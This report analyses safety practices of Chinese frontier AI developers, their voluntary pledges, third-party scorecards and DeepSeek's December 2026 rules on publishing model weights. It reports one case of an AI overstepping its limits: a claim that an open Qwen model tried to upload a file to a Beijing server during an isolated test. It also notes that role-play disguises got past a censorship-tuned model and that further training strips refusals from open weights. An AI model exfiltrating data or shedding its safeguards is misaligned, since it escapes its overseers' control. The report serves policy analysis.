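# Safety practices of Chinese frontier AI developers and the influence of safety advocates on them

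## The developers, their models and what counts as a safety practice

Frontier AI models are general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability available at the time. The main Chinese companies building them are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Tencent, ByteDance and MiniMax. Their safety practices are the steps they take to keep these models from causing severe harm: excluding some data from training, testing models before release, and deciding whether to let outsiders download them. Safety advocates, meaning researchers, evaluators and campaign groups outside government, press the companies to do more. It is hard to tell whether this pressure works, because criticism, state requirements, hacking incidents and commercial interest all grew in the same months of 2026.

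Much depends on how a company releases a model. Every model consists of billions or trillions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training adjusts. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and offer access through a website or programming interface (a hosted service), or publish them as files that anyone may download, run and modify (open weights). Chinese developers won much of their following abroad with open weights, but several became more cautious about publishing them in the autumn of 2026.

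### The companies

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, grew out of a hedge fund that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also set up. DeepSeek raised about 100 billion yuan ahead of a planned share listing, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *DeepSeek drops enhanced coding agent with aim to rival Anthropic* (2026). In September, DeepSeek (2026) introduced its current model, V4.1-Flash, as the smallest of a new family, with a larger V4.1-Pro to come. The weights are open under the MIT licence, which permits commercial use and imposes almost no conditions, as Franzen (2026) reported in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*.

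Alibaba, the listed e-commerce and cloud group, makes the Qwen models. It launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026 and kept its weights closed, unlike those of earlier Qwen flagships (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Alibaba plans to release smaller Qwen4 models with open weights, according to Mint's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max AI model*.

By contrast, the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI offered its flagship model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, as a hosted service in late October and put the weights on the Hugging Face download site in the first week of November, as TechNode reported in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

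Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, began at Tsinghua University and has traded on the Hong Kong exchange since January 2026. It released GLM-5.4 in November to paying subscribers only. According to Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA*, the company says it will publish the weights once it finishes hardening the model's security, but it has given no date. 吕 (2026) reported in *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出* that GLM-5.5, a flagship of about three trillion parameters, may follow in December.

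Tencent, the publicly listed owner of the messaging service WeChat, calls its models Hunyuan or, more recently, Hy. Tencent (2026) announced Hy4 on 4 November and promised to release its weights within days, along with system cards, which are documents describing a model's tests and limits.

ByteDance, the privately held company behind TikTok, mostly keeps its models closed. It offers Seed 2.1, released in June 2026, through its Doubao assistant, its coding tool TRAE and an API (杨, 2026, *字节豆包Seed2.1 正式发布*). It published one model, Seed-OSS, in 2025, and its Seed team reports directly to ByteDance's chief executive and its founder (聯合新聞網, *字節跳動：陸本土AI晶片將為大規模訓練提供支撐*). MiniMax, a smaller Shanghai company that has also been listed in Hong Kong since January 2026, has published model weights, including those of M2.

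### How far they stand behind the leading American models

Chinese models' rankings vary with the measure. Arena, a platform best known for asking users to vote between two anonymous answers, provisionally placed Qwen4-Max first among Chinese models and fifth overall in a ranking of user preference, behind Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta, according to ABC Color's *Alibaba presenta su nuevo modelo de IA, Qwen4-Max* (2026). Arena also ranks agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools, using more than 17,500 real sessions to measure whether users confirmed that the job was done, how often they complained and how often commands failed. Kimi K3.1 Pro came first among open-weight models and thirteenth overall in the agent ranking, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

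Benchmarks, which score models on fixed sets of tasks, give a more uneven picture. In the comparison that IT之家 printed, Kimi K3.1 Pro reached 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On a scientific version of the same test Kimi fell to 38.1%, while Astra scored 68.1%. The distance was also wide on two cybersecurity tests:

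| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 74.7 | 91.0 | 100 | 54.4 |
| ExploitGym | 20.7 | 34.5 | 42.4 | 15.0 |

Part of the cyber gap is deliberate, since Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the model's training. Scores that developers publish themselves also deserve some distrust. Opus 5.5 scored 66.4% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in Moonshot's tests but, Stan reported, 59.6% in Alibaba's charts for Qwen4-Max. That difference of almost seven points is larger than many of the leads the two companies advertise.

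These figures don't measure the lag in months, or danger directly. For severe harm, a model's overall rank matters less than its score in a particular field. A model can trail the leaders overall and still be strong at the one task that worries people, as Exame noted in *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) when describing DeepSeek's new release policy.

### What a developer controls after release

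When someone asks a hosted model for help breaking into a company's network, the request goes to the developer's server, where a filter may block it before the model processes it. A second filter may block the model's answer. The developer can also keep a record and suspend the account. If the model did help, the developer can tighten the filters the next day, retrain the model or take it offline, and the change reaches every user at once. DeepSeek used this control in September 2026, when it announced that from the 14th it would send all requests for its older V4-Pro model to V4.1-Flash, a change that required no action from customers of the hosted service and that they could not have stopped.

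When a model's weights are open, the same sequence runs on someone else's machine. The Russian cloud company MWS, for instance, added DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash to its catalogue in November and processes customers' requests on its own infrastructure inside Russia, as CNews reported in *В GPT Model Hub от MWS Cloud стала доступна DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (2026). DeepSeek therefore has no account to suspend, and MWS decides whether to filter the traffic.

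Service-side filters do not protect downloaded copies, because they are separate programs on the host's servers and are not part of the weights. The weights contain only the results of training: skills, gaps in knowledge, and a learned tendency to refuse certain requests. That tendency is weak protection. Shakeel Hashim wrote in *The problem with DeepSeek*, a December 2025 article in the newsletter Transformer, that such guardrails are "trivial to remove" from open-weight models. АиФ, in *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?*, described the usual method, which is to train the model a little further until the built-in limits are gone, and reported that attackers had already used such models to write viruses and hacking programs. Filling a gap in knowledge takes more effort, though someone with the right data and enough computing power can try.

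Fixes made after release have a similar problem. A repaired model is a new set of files, and it helps only if the person running the old set chooses to replace it. MWS seems to install updates, since it lists a build numbered 1017, apparently a revision from 17 October. But nobody can force a less careful host to do the same, and an attacker has good reason to keep the version that works for him. Withdrawing a model does not help much either. Hashim gave the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that people found, after its release, could produce child sexual abuse material. The model was removed from its official location but still circulates.

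Developers keep some control over their models through the licence. Moonshot requires a separate agreement from any company that offers Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. That term is mainly commercial, but Z.ai went further with GLM-5.3 by requiring a security review from providers with revenue above $10 billion, Xataka reported. Such terms can bind large, visible companies, which have something to lose in court, but they do not stop criminal groups.

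Size is a more practical limit on who can run these models. IT之家 calculated that the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro take up about 5.6 terabytes at standard precision and about 1.4 terabytes after heavy compression, so hardly anyone can run it at home. For now, mostly cloud providers and well-funded organisations will have working copies of the largest models. Size offers less protection with DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which has 552 billion parameters and is about a fifth of the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

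There are also safety arguments for releasing model weights openly. Moonshot argues that open models help more organisations inspect and secure their software, including old systems that get little attention, according to the Reuters story *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* in The Indian Express. Independent testers can also examine open weights in ways that a closed service does not allow. Both benefits are real, but the developer still cannot correct a mistake in weights it has already published. It therefore needs better evidence before publishing a model's weights than before offering the model only as a hosted service.

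### Three things called safety

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. Chinese companies and officials use it for at least three different aims, so a claim that a model is "safe" may concern only one of them.

For Chinese developers, "safety" often means controlling political and illegal content. In September 2025 Huawei and Zhejiang University presented DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a DeepSeek model retrained to avoid "toxic and harmful speech, politically sensitive content, and incitement to illegal behavior". *Huawei Unveils ‘Safe’ DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Content Rules* (Jackson, 2025) reports that the model blocked nearly all of 14 common kinds of threat in ordinary use, but that its success rate was somewhat above 40% when users disguised their requests, for instance as role-play. These figures are very weak evidence of whether the model could help someone make a pathogen.

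In other cases, safety means data protection. DeepSeek's undated disclosure on how it trains its models details how the company screens personal information out of training data, anonymises user input and lets users opt out. On misuse, it lists privacy, copyright, data security, content safety, bias and discrimination. It also mentions internal risk management and red-team testing, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, but not cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control.

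The main subject here is the prevention of severe harm. DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 covers four risks of this kind: cyberattacks, chemical or biological threats, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In the first two, a model could give an attacker skills he would otherwise lack. Harmful manipulation means using models to deceive or steer people, possibly in large numbers. Loss of control means an AI system acting outside human direction in ways that people cannot readily correct or stop.

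Censorship and the prevention of severe harm can use the same methods even when their aims differ. A company can use the same filters and refusal training to block questions about Taiwan and nerve agents, so experience with censorship probably makes some severe-harm measures easier to build. A single incident can also raise concerns about both data security and control of the model. According to Stan, the Canadian developer Cohere said in October 2026 that an open Qwen model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during an isolated test. Most readers probably took this as a data scandal, but if the account is right, the model also acted outside its limits, which is a small instance of the control problem.

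### Who presses for more safety

Western campaign groups work mainly through publicity. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, publishes the best-known scorecard, the AI Safety Index, which has graded DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba alongside their US competitors. The institute is funded by donations, the largest from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Journalists and think-tank researchers add to the pressure. Hashim, for example, complained that DeepSeek had released V3.2, a strong open-weight model, without mentioning any pre-release safety tests. Academic testers, who are funded by university salaries and research grants, usually campaign less. They publish how a model behaved under attack and leave the policy conclusions to others.

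Chinese organisations have closer access. Concordia AI is a social enterprise in Beijing, a business with a declared public purpose. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) reports that in July 2025 Concordia published a framework for managing frontier risks, written with Shanghai AI Lab, and an analysis of the risks of Chinese and foreign models. Fangcun AI, a company led by chief executive Li Xiaojian and chief scientist Dong Yinpeng, tests models and develops safety products. It recently published an independent assessment of DeepSeek's 4.1 version, according to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Li said that the assessment was not aimed at DeepSeek in particular and that a faster-growing industry has more need of third-party evaluators. The second claim may well be true, but Fangcun also has a commercial interest in making it.

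Safety advocates in China are often not clearly separate from the state. Shanghai AI Lab, Concordia's partner, has state backing. So does the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing institutions that was founded in February 2025 and represents China in international discussions of AI safety. Elmgren and colleagues found that, as of October 2025, it had no staff or budget of its own. Its members include people who care about catastrophic risk and whom the government listens to. Some of them may do more for safety than any campaign group, but when they succeed, it is hard to tell whether they persuaded the government or were speaking on its behalf.

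Governments and rival companies also criticise Chinese models, but they should be distinguished from safety advocates because they have other interests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests Chinese models for a government that also restricts chip exports to China, and Cohere sells models that compete with Qwen. Their findings may be correct, but a developer that acts on them is responding to a state or a competitor rather than to advocates.

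### What counts as influence

An advocate has influenced a developer if, without the advocate, the developer would not have changed its practice or would have changed it later. For example, an advocate who gets a company to run a test a year earlier than planned has had influence. Practice means what a company does with its models: what it trains on, tests, releases or holds back. A new policy document is a change in practice only to the extent that later decisions follow it. Indirect influence also counts, such as when an advocate persuades a standards committee and the committee's guidance changes what the company does, though outsiders can rarely trace every step.

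Alibaba had probably decided to filter Qwen4-Max's training data before Cohere complained. Stan's report on Qwen4-Max describes Alibaba's new safety measures, including the removal of training data that would strengthen attack skills, and notes that they followed scrutiny of earlier Qwen models, including Cohere's complaint. That order alone is little evidence that the scrutiny led to the measures. Cohere complained in late October, and a preview of Qwen4-Max opened on 11 November. About two weeks is very little time to filter the data and train a model of 2.4 trillion parameters on what remains. The complaint also concerned an unwanted file transfer, which removing hacking data would not obviously prevent.

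DeepSeek's case is harder to judge. In July 2026 Liang told investors that the company would open even its most powerful models, according to Russian-language accounts that АиФ cited. Five months later the company reserved the right to withhold weights. Critics such as Hashim had been asking for more caution since at least the previous December, so they may have influenced the change, but DeepSeek may equally have been responding to the state, to the hacking incidents or to the growing abilities of its own models. Better evidence of influence would be DeepSeek adopting a measure that only one critic had proposed, or an insider's account of why the company changed its mind.

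## What Chinese developers have pledged and what they have disclosed

Most of the large Chinese developers have signed a voluntary safety pledge. A few joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments), which companies first made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Many more signed a domestic pledge, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (the Chinese AI Safety Commitments), in December 2024. Neither pledge is legally binding, but safety advocates can point to them when pressing companies, which cannot dismiss their own promises as easily as demands from a foreign campaign group.

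### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024 with 16 companies. Zhipu, now Z.ai, was the only Chinese one. All 16 promised to publish a frontier safety framework, a set of rules for testing a model for severe risks and deciding what must follow from the results. They had until the next AI summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a page in an archive of AI laws and policies, has eight clauses. Under them, the companies promise the following:

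- Clause I: to assess a model's risks before deploying it and, where appropriate, before and during training, taking account of outside evaluations.
- Clause II: to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" without adequate safeguards, to explain how they chose them, and to monitor how close a model comes.
- Clause III: to explain how safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds, including security for unreleased weights.
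- Clause IV: to set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy it at all if safeguards cannot bring the risk down.
- Clause V: to keep improving their ability to do all this.
- Clause VI: to assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources to the work.
- Clause VII: to publish how they carry out the commitments, unless that would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. They still share the details with trusted parties such as their home government.
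- Clause VIII: to explain what part, if any, governments, academics, civil society and the public play in assessing the risks and checking compliance.

Suppose a company decides that it will not tolerate a model that gives a layman real help in making a nerve agent. It tests a new model before release and finds that it gives such help. The company then adds filters, trains the model to refuse, and tests again. If the model still gives that help, clause IV rules out release. The clause is harder to satisfy for a company that publishes weights, because neither protection is reliable in a downloaded copy. To take the clause seriously, such a company would have to run the second test without the filters and with the refusals trained away.

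One weakness of the commitments is that each company sets its own thresholds and judges its own results. The text also does not define "severe". The UK government still emphasized clause IV in its announcement and noted that companies from China and the United Arab Emirates had accepted it.

The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records an update on 7 February 2025 that added organisations to the list. The regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported that these were Nvidia, Magic AI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI. With Z.ai, that makes three Chinese signatories. DeepSeek and Alibaba have not signed, according to a grading sheet from the Future of Life Institute. Tencent, ByteDance and Moonshot are not among the original 16 signatories or the additions that MLex reported.

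Singer (2025) reported in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit. He thought the companies' absence did not necessarily reflect a lack of interest.

None of the three Chinese signatories met the deadline. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks published frameworks in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In March 2025, METR listed Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI among the signatories without one. By December, Nvidia had published a framework and was no longer listed among them, but the three Chinese companies still were. Mistral of France, Inflection AI of the United States and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates had not published a framework either.

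Sources disagree about whether Z.ai has published a framework. The Future of Life Institute's grading sheet describes it as published, with implementation in progress. METR's list contradicts this, as does a later edition of the institute's scorecard. That edition, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), recommended in July 2026 that Z.ai publish a full framework because it had none. The later statement is probably right, in which case Z.ai had missed its deadline by well over a year.

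### The Chinese AI Safety Commitments

China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance released the domestic pledge in December 2024. The alliance works under the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) lists 17 signatories, including Alibaba, Tencent, Zhipu, Baidu, Huawei, ByteDance's cloud subsidiary Volcano Engine, DeepSeek and MiniMax, but not Moonshot. AGORA's translation gives the legal names of DeepSeek and MiniMax as "DeepQuest" and "Xiyu".

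The pledge has six parts. The companies promise to name a leader responsible for AI safety, set up "specialized teams" to assess risks, and manage risk from development through to deployment. They promise to have red-teaming experts "rigorously test AI models prior to their release or update". They promise to protect training data and customers' data. They also promise to secure the hardware and software their models run on. They promise to disclose their safety measures and to explain each model's capabilities, limitations and potential risks. The last part covers research on safety, including "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots.

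Singer thought the Seoul text had directly inspired the Chinese one, because the two share specific promises and sometimes identical language. In his view, China often launches a domestic version of an international idea first, which gives the idea Chinese roots and makes it easier to defend at home. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and official language, was much less impressed. Its *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) uses the pledge as an example of "imagined convergence", in which Western observers see their own worries in Chinese documents that use the word "safety" differently.

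The wording gives some support to both readings:

| Subject | Seoul commitments | Chinese AI Safety Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on risk | Thresholds for intolerable risk, with reasons and examples | "Realistic safety risk baselines" that each company defines |
| If a model exceeds the limit | No development or deployment unless safeguards bring the risk down | No stated consequence |
| Published framework | Due by February 2025 | None, only general disclosure of safety measures |
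| Tests before release | Red-teaming for "severe and novel threats" | Red-teaming, with priority for reasoning, decision-making and reliability in fields such as healthcare, finance and law |
| Role of outsiders | Companies explain who takes part and how | A general reference to oversight by stakeholders |
| Open models | No specific duty | "Appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives" |
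| Data and infrastructure | Security for unreleased weights | Encryption, access controls, penetration tests and an incident response plan |

The sceptics have the stronger argument here. The biggest gap is in the first two rows. A baseline without a consequence doesn't oblige a company to hold anything back, and the Chinese word translated as "realistic" is closer to "suited to actual needs", which gives companies even more leeway. The testing clause is also weaker. A company could meet it by checking that its model gives sound medical and legal answers, without testing whether the model can help someone attack a power grid.

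Singer suggested that the limits may be missing because the Chinese government found red lines too restrictive. It wanted AI to help the economy and was still repairing the damage from its earlier crackdown on technology companies.

The Chinese companies did, however, promise more on open models and data security than the Seoul signatories did. The sentence on open source is short and vague, but it covers the form of release Chinese developers rely on most. An advocate could fairly ask DeepSeek or Alibaba which safety measures they took before publishing a particular set of weights.

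Clause IV of the Seoul text has also restrained its Western signatories less than its wording suggests, so a Chinese company that signed today would be joining a commitment that its best-known backers have already loosened. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a red line. Some of them now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

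The domestic pledge may matter more as an early draft of regulation. Singer pointed to a precedent from 2019 and 2020, when working groups of the same alliance drew up recommendations and a self-discipline pledge that later formed the basis for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If that happens again, the pledge's wording and the people who helped write it will have had considerable influence on regulation.

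### The second round in 2025

CAICT presented an expanded version at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, together with Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Lab and another state research institute. It appeared under the name of the China AI Safety and Development Association. Secrss (2025), a Chinese cybersecurity news site, reprinted the announcement and the full text in both languages.

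Most of the wording is unchanged. A new seventh commitment covers international cooperation and sharing experience in assessing risks. The sixth now includes a promise to study how people might abuse AI systems "in frontier fields" and to prevent such abuse in high-risk scenarios. This addition is closer to the concerns of the Seoul text than anything in the first version because it could cover biological weapons or cyberattacks, although it mentions neither. The drafters also removed the phrase about "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots, which was the pledge's only reference to loss of control. The pledge still contains no thresholds and no promise to withhold a dangerous model.

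Whether DeepSeek declined to join this round is disputed. Elmgren and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that several important parties, most notably DeepSeek, were "conspicuously absent" from it. A reader commenting on the article objected that the July text was only the alliance's plan for future work, so companies had not yet had a chance to sign it. The reader also said that DeepSeek and other large companies had just disclosed how they were carrying out the original commitments, seven months after signing them.

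DeepSeek's absence is weak evidence that the company had become less committed to safety, because it might not have belonged to the group that launched the document. The announcement that Secrss reprinted partly supports this explanation. It lists no companies and presents the text as an initiative of the association's members, but CAICT also said there that it would next work with "signatory companies" on disclosure and testing.

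No further round of signatures appears to have followed. CAICT moved on to guidance and testing. In January 2026 it published *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, a long report on how companies should organise safety work, and it later opened a new series of evaluations with the alliance's help. An earlier series, from July 2025, covered 15 models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, gives some of the results of that earlier series. CAICT put one model in its safest class, three in the low-risk class and nine in the medium-risk class. The other two presumably did worse. But CAICT made most of the results anonymous, so users of Qwen or DeepSeek can't tell whether their model is one of the two.

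### Tests that stay inside the company

The South China Morning Post reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek had evaluated its models for frontier risks without releasing the results. The tests reportedly covered self-replication, meaning a model's ability to copy itself to other machines, and the ability to carry out cyberattacks. The report relied on a single unnamed source, which is thin evidence. It is still plausible, because DeepSeek has the technical skill to run such tests without much trouble and its public disclosure on how it trains models mentions red-team testing in general terms.

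A company that tests for severe risks may withhold the results out of caution, because a detailed list of the attacks a model can carry out is useful to attackers, especially when they can download the weights. Clause VII of the Seoul commitments makes an exception for such dangerous details, but it hardly covers a summary. A company can publish which risks it tested, how severe it judged them and what it did about them without explaining how to break into a network.

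Another reason is that Chinese companies have little obligation to publish. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, China's binding rules mostly concern applications and their effects on users, and do not require developers to publish risk assessments based on what a model can do. A company may also prefer to show its results to officials in private, as it would with other sensitive matters. A bad result would also be awkward for a developer that had already published the model's weights. All of these explanations are equally compatible with serious testing and with very little testing, so outsiders cannot tell which is happening.

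### How many models have a published result

In October 2026, SemiAnalysis tried to quantify safety disclosure across 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine Chinese companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. The researchers searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports for safety results about specific models. They counted figures and substantive conclusions, but not general claims that a company had trained a model safely or tested it.

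Press reports used different numbers from this count, mainly 3.6% and 1.1%. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* gives both, and they answer different questions:

| Published safety result | Models | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| At any time | 31 | 3.6% |
| At or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

The 31 models include the nine, so developers published results for the other 22 only after release. Late publication matters most for open weights, because a developer cannot recall them. The table does not account for another 13 models. These had some disclosure but no qualifying result, most likely because they came with general statements that fell short of the definition.

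The percentages make disclosure look rarer than it is among the models that matter most. Most of the 857 entries are smaller, specialised or older models, since nine companies can't have built that many frontier models in less than six years. SemiAnalysis sorted them into 741 models for products and 116 for research, according to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). SemiAnalysis also did not extend a flagship's result to other sizes and versions of the same model. If a company released a flagship with five smaller versions and published a thorough test of the flagship alone, the count would include one model with a result and five without. People using a small version would still lack test results for it, but few people worry that a small version will help someone build a weapon.

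The count is generous in another respect, because a result on toxic language, privacy or refusals was enough to qualify. Some of the 31 models may therefore have no published test of any severe risk.

SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks together. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major models. But SemiAnalysis gave no comparable count for American companies, whose small models and minor updates might also do poorly under the same rules.

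SemiAnalysis warned against ranking companies by their percentages, since they name and count versions differently. It also noted that a missing result does not prove that a company skipped the test. The study ended before Tencent promised system cards for Hy4 and before DeepSeek issued its December 2026 policy on model releases, so it describes Chinese practice just before several companies changed it.

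### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on safety twice a year. It aims to create "reputational pressure" that offsets the commercial reward for cutting corners, according to the two-page summary of its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The fourth edition, from July 2026, uses evidence up to 3 June and covers nine companies, three of them Chinese.

Seven outside experts grade each company in six areas. They read evidence that the institute's staff collect on 37 indicators across those areas, drawn from public documents, news reports, benchmark results and a survey of the companies. The experts judge against an absolute standard and decide for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages their grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4.0, a C 2.0 and an F 0, and keeps the individual grades confidential.

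Z.ai received a D- with 0.88 points, Alibaba Cloud a D- with 0.87, and DeepSeek an F with 0.47. Anthropic came first with 2.66 points, only a C+. DeepSeek and Z.ai had both earned a D in the previous edition, while Alibaba stayed at D-. The hundredth of a point between Z.ai and Alibaba means nothing, but they differ somewhat by area:

| Area | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | F | F |
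| Current harms | C- | C- | D- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F |
| Existential safety | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- |

The reviewers considered Z.ai more transparent than its Chinese peers and noted that it builds some safety research into its products. They credited Alibaba with telling the public more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. They had no praise for DeepSeek. They criticized all three companies for having no published safety framework and said their ratings mostly reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own initiative. The institute quoted a judgment of "complete passivity" on companies that leave existential safety entirely to government guidance.

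The survey may explain part of the difference between the companies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Z.ai answered it but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. Reviewers therefore had only public material for those two. If DeepSeek had told them about its unpublished tests, it might have scored better on risk assessment.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

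*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Stanford and other universities, is a narrower measure. It scores companies on openness, not on whether they act safely. DeepSeek scored 32 out of 100. The index has 100 yes-or-no questions about how a company builds its model, what the model can do and how people use it, and a company gets one point for each item it discloses adequately.

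DeepSeek looks fairly ordinary by this measure. OpenAI scored 35 points, Meta 31 and Alibaba 26. But a company earns as many points for disclosing its energy use as for disclosing how it assessed a risk. A developer that writes detailed technical papers, as DeepSeek does, can therefore score points without publishing any tests for severe harm. This largely explains how the same company can fail the AI Safety Index and still score close to OpenAI here.

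### Whether the scorecards favour Western paperwork

The AI Safety Index supports the objection that these scorecards measure how well a company completes Western paperwork. Ten of its indicators concern information sharing, and five of those cover voluntary commitments: reporting under a G7 process, the European Union's code of practice, the Seoul commitments, the institute's own survey, and an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. China is not a member of the G7 or the EU. The list omits the Chinese AI Safety Commitments, which DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu all signed.

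The grades by area also support this. Z.ai and Alibaba got their best grades on current harms, where both beat Meta's D-. Four of the nine indicators in that area are benchmarks, which depend much more on how a model behaves than on what its developer has written. Both companies scored far lower on governance, which depends heavily on published policies.

But the objection can't explain most of the result. Mistral, a French company, came last, and Elon Musk's xAI also got an F, so being Western and familiar with Western forms did not help them much. One of the seven reviewers, Yi Zeng, heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. SemiAnalysis required no particular format and would have accepted a single meaningful sentence about a named model in a Chinese launch note, but it found none for 813 models.

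The better reply to the objection comes from the Chinese pledge itself. In December 2024, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu promised to test models before release, disclose their safety measures and tell the public about potential risks. They did not promise to publish every test result, so a missing result doesn't prove they broke the pledge. But users who aren't told whether a model can help with a cyberattack haven't learned much about its potential risks. An advocate in Beijing can make that complaint without mentioning Seoul, the G7 or an American scorecard.

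## How DeepSeek decides whether a model may be downloaded

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published the twelve-page *DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary* in the Transparency Center on its website. Unlike the Chinese AI Safety Commitments, the policy sets a consequence for a model that is too dangerous. If a model matches the world's leading systems in a risky field, DeepSeek will keep its weights closed unless it finds the remaining risk is safely below its red lines, the levels of risk it will not accept.

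DeepSeek describes the policy as an internal framework, according to 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026). The public document is a summary, so the company's staff may work from more detailed rules. DeepSeek uses "systemic risk", a term also found in EU law, to mean the severe harms that could result from a general-purpose model's powerful abilities, which people can use for good or harm.

According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, DeepSeek still supports open weights, arguing that they help research and economic innovation, make models more transparent and strengthen society's defences. Exame quoted the company as writing that the question is rarely whether to release a model, and more often through which channel and on what conditions.

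### From the first test to the release

DeepSeek assesses each model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It uses three kinds of test, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). Capability tests measure what the model can do, propensity tests measure what it is inclined to do, and the third kind checks whether the safeguards work.

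The difference between capability and propensity matters most for loss of control. According to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive people but has no inclination to do so from one that has both the ability and the inclination. DeepSeek also considers what resources a model can use and where it runs. But for open weights, a good propensity result is weak evidence, because anyone who downloads the model can train it to behave differently.

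DeepSeek then compares the model's capabilities with two reference points. One is the strongest open-weight model available. The other is a set of frontier models that people can use only through controlled channels, such as a website or programming interface. The result is a level, from L1 to L3, in each of the four areas. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* and Yicai Global give these conditions for publishing the weights:

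| Level | Capability in the area | What DeepSeek must do before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Complete the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier models | Analyse the risk against its red lines, apply strict safeguards, obtain the ethics committee's approval and consider a staged release |
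| L3 | At or above the frontier models | Find a sufficient safety margin below the red lines, record it internally and obtain the committee's approval |

DeepSeek sets the level separately for each area, not by a model's overall ranking, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). A model with a mediocre overall score can therefore still be L3 in cyber.

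Every candidate for open release must also be tested without service-side filters. This is a sensible minimum, but during these tests the model still has its trained refusals, which an attacker can remove. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, it trained the model to perform malicious tasks and measured how dangerous it had become, according to *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, an opinion article by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel. Press accounts of DeepSeek's policy mention only testing without filters. If DeepSeek doesn't also test with the refusals removed, it will underestimate what a determined attacker can get out of a published model.

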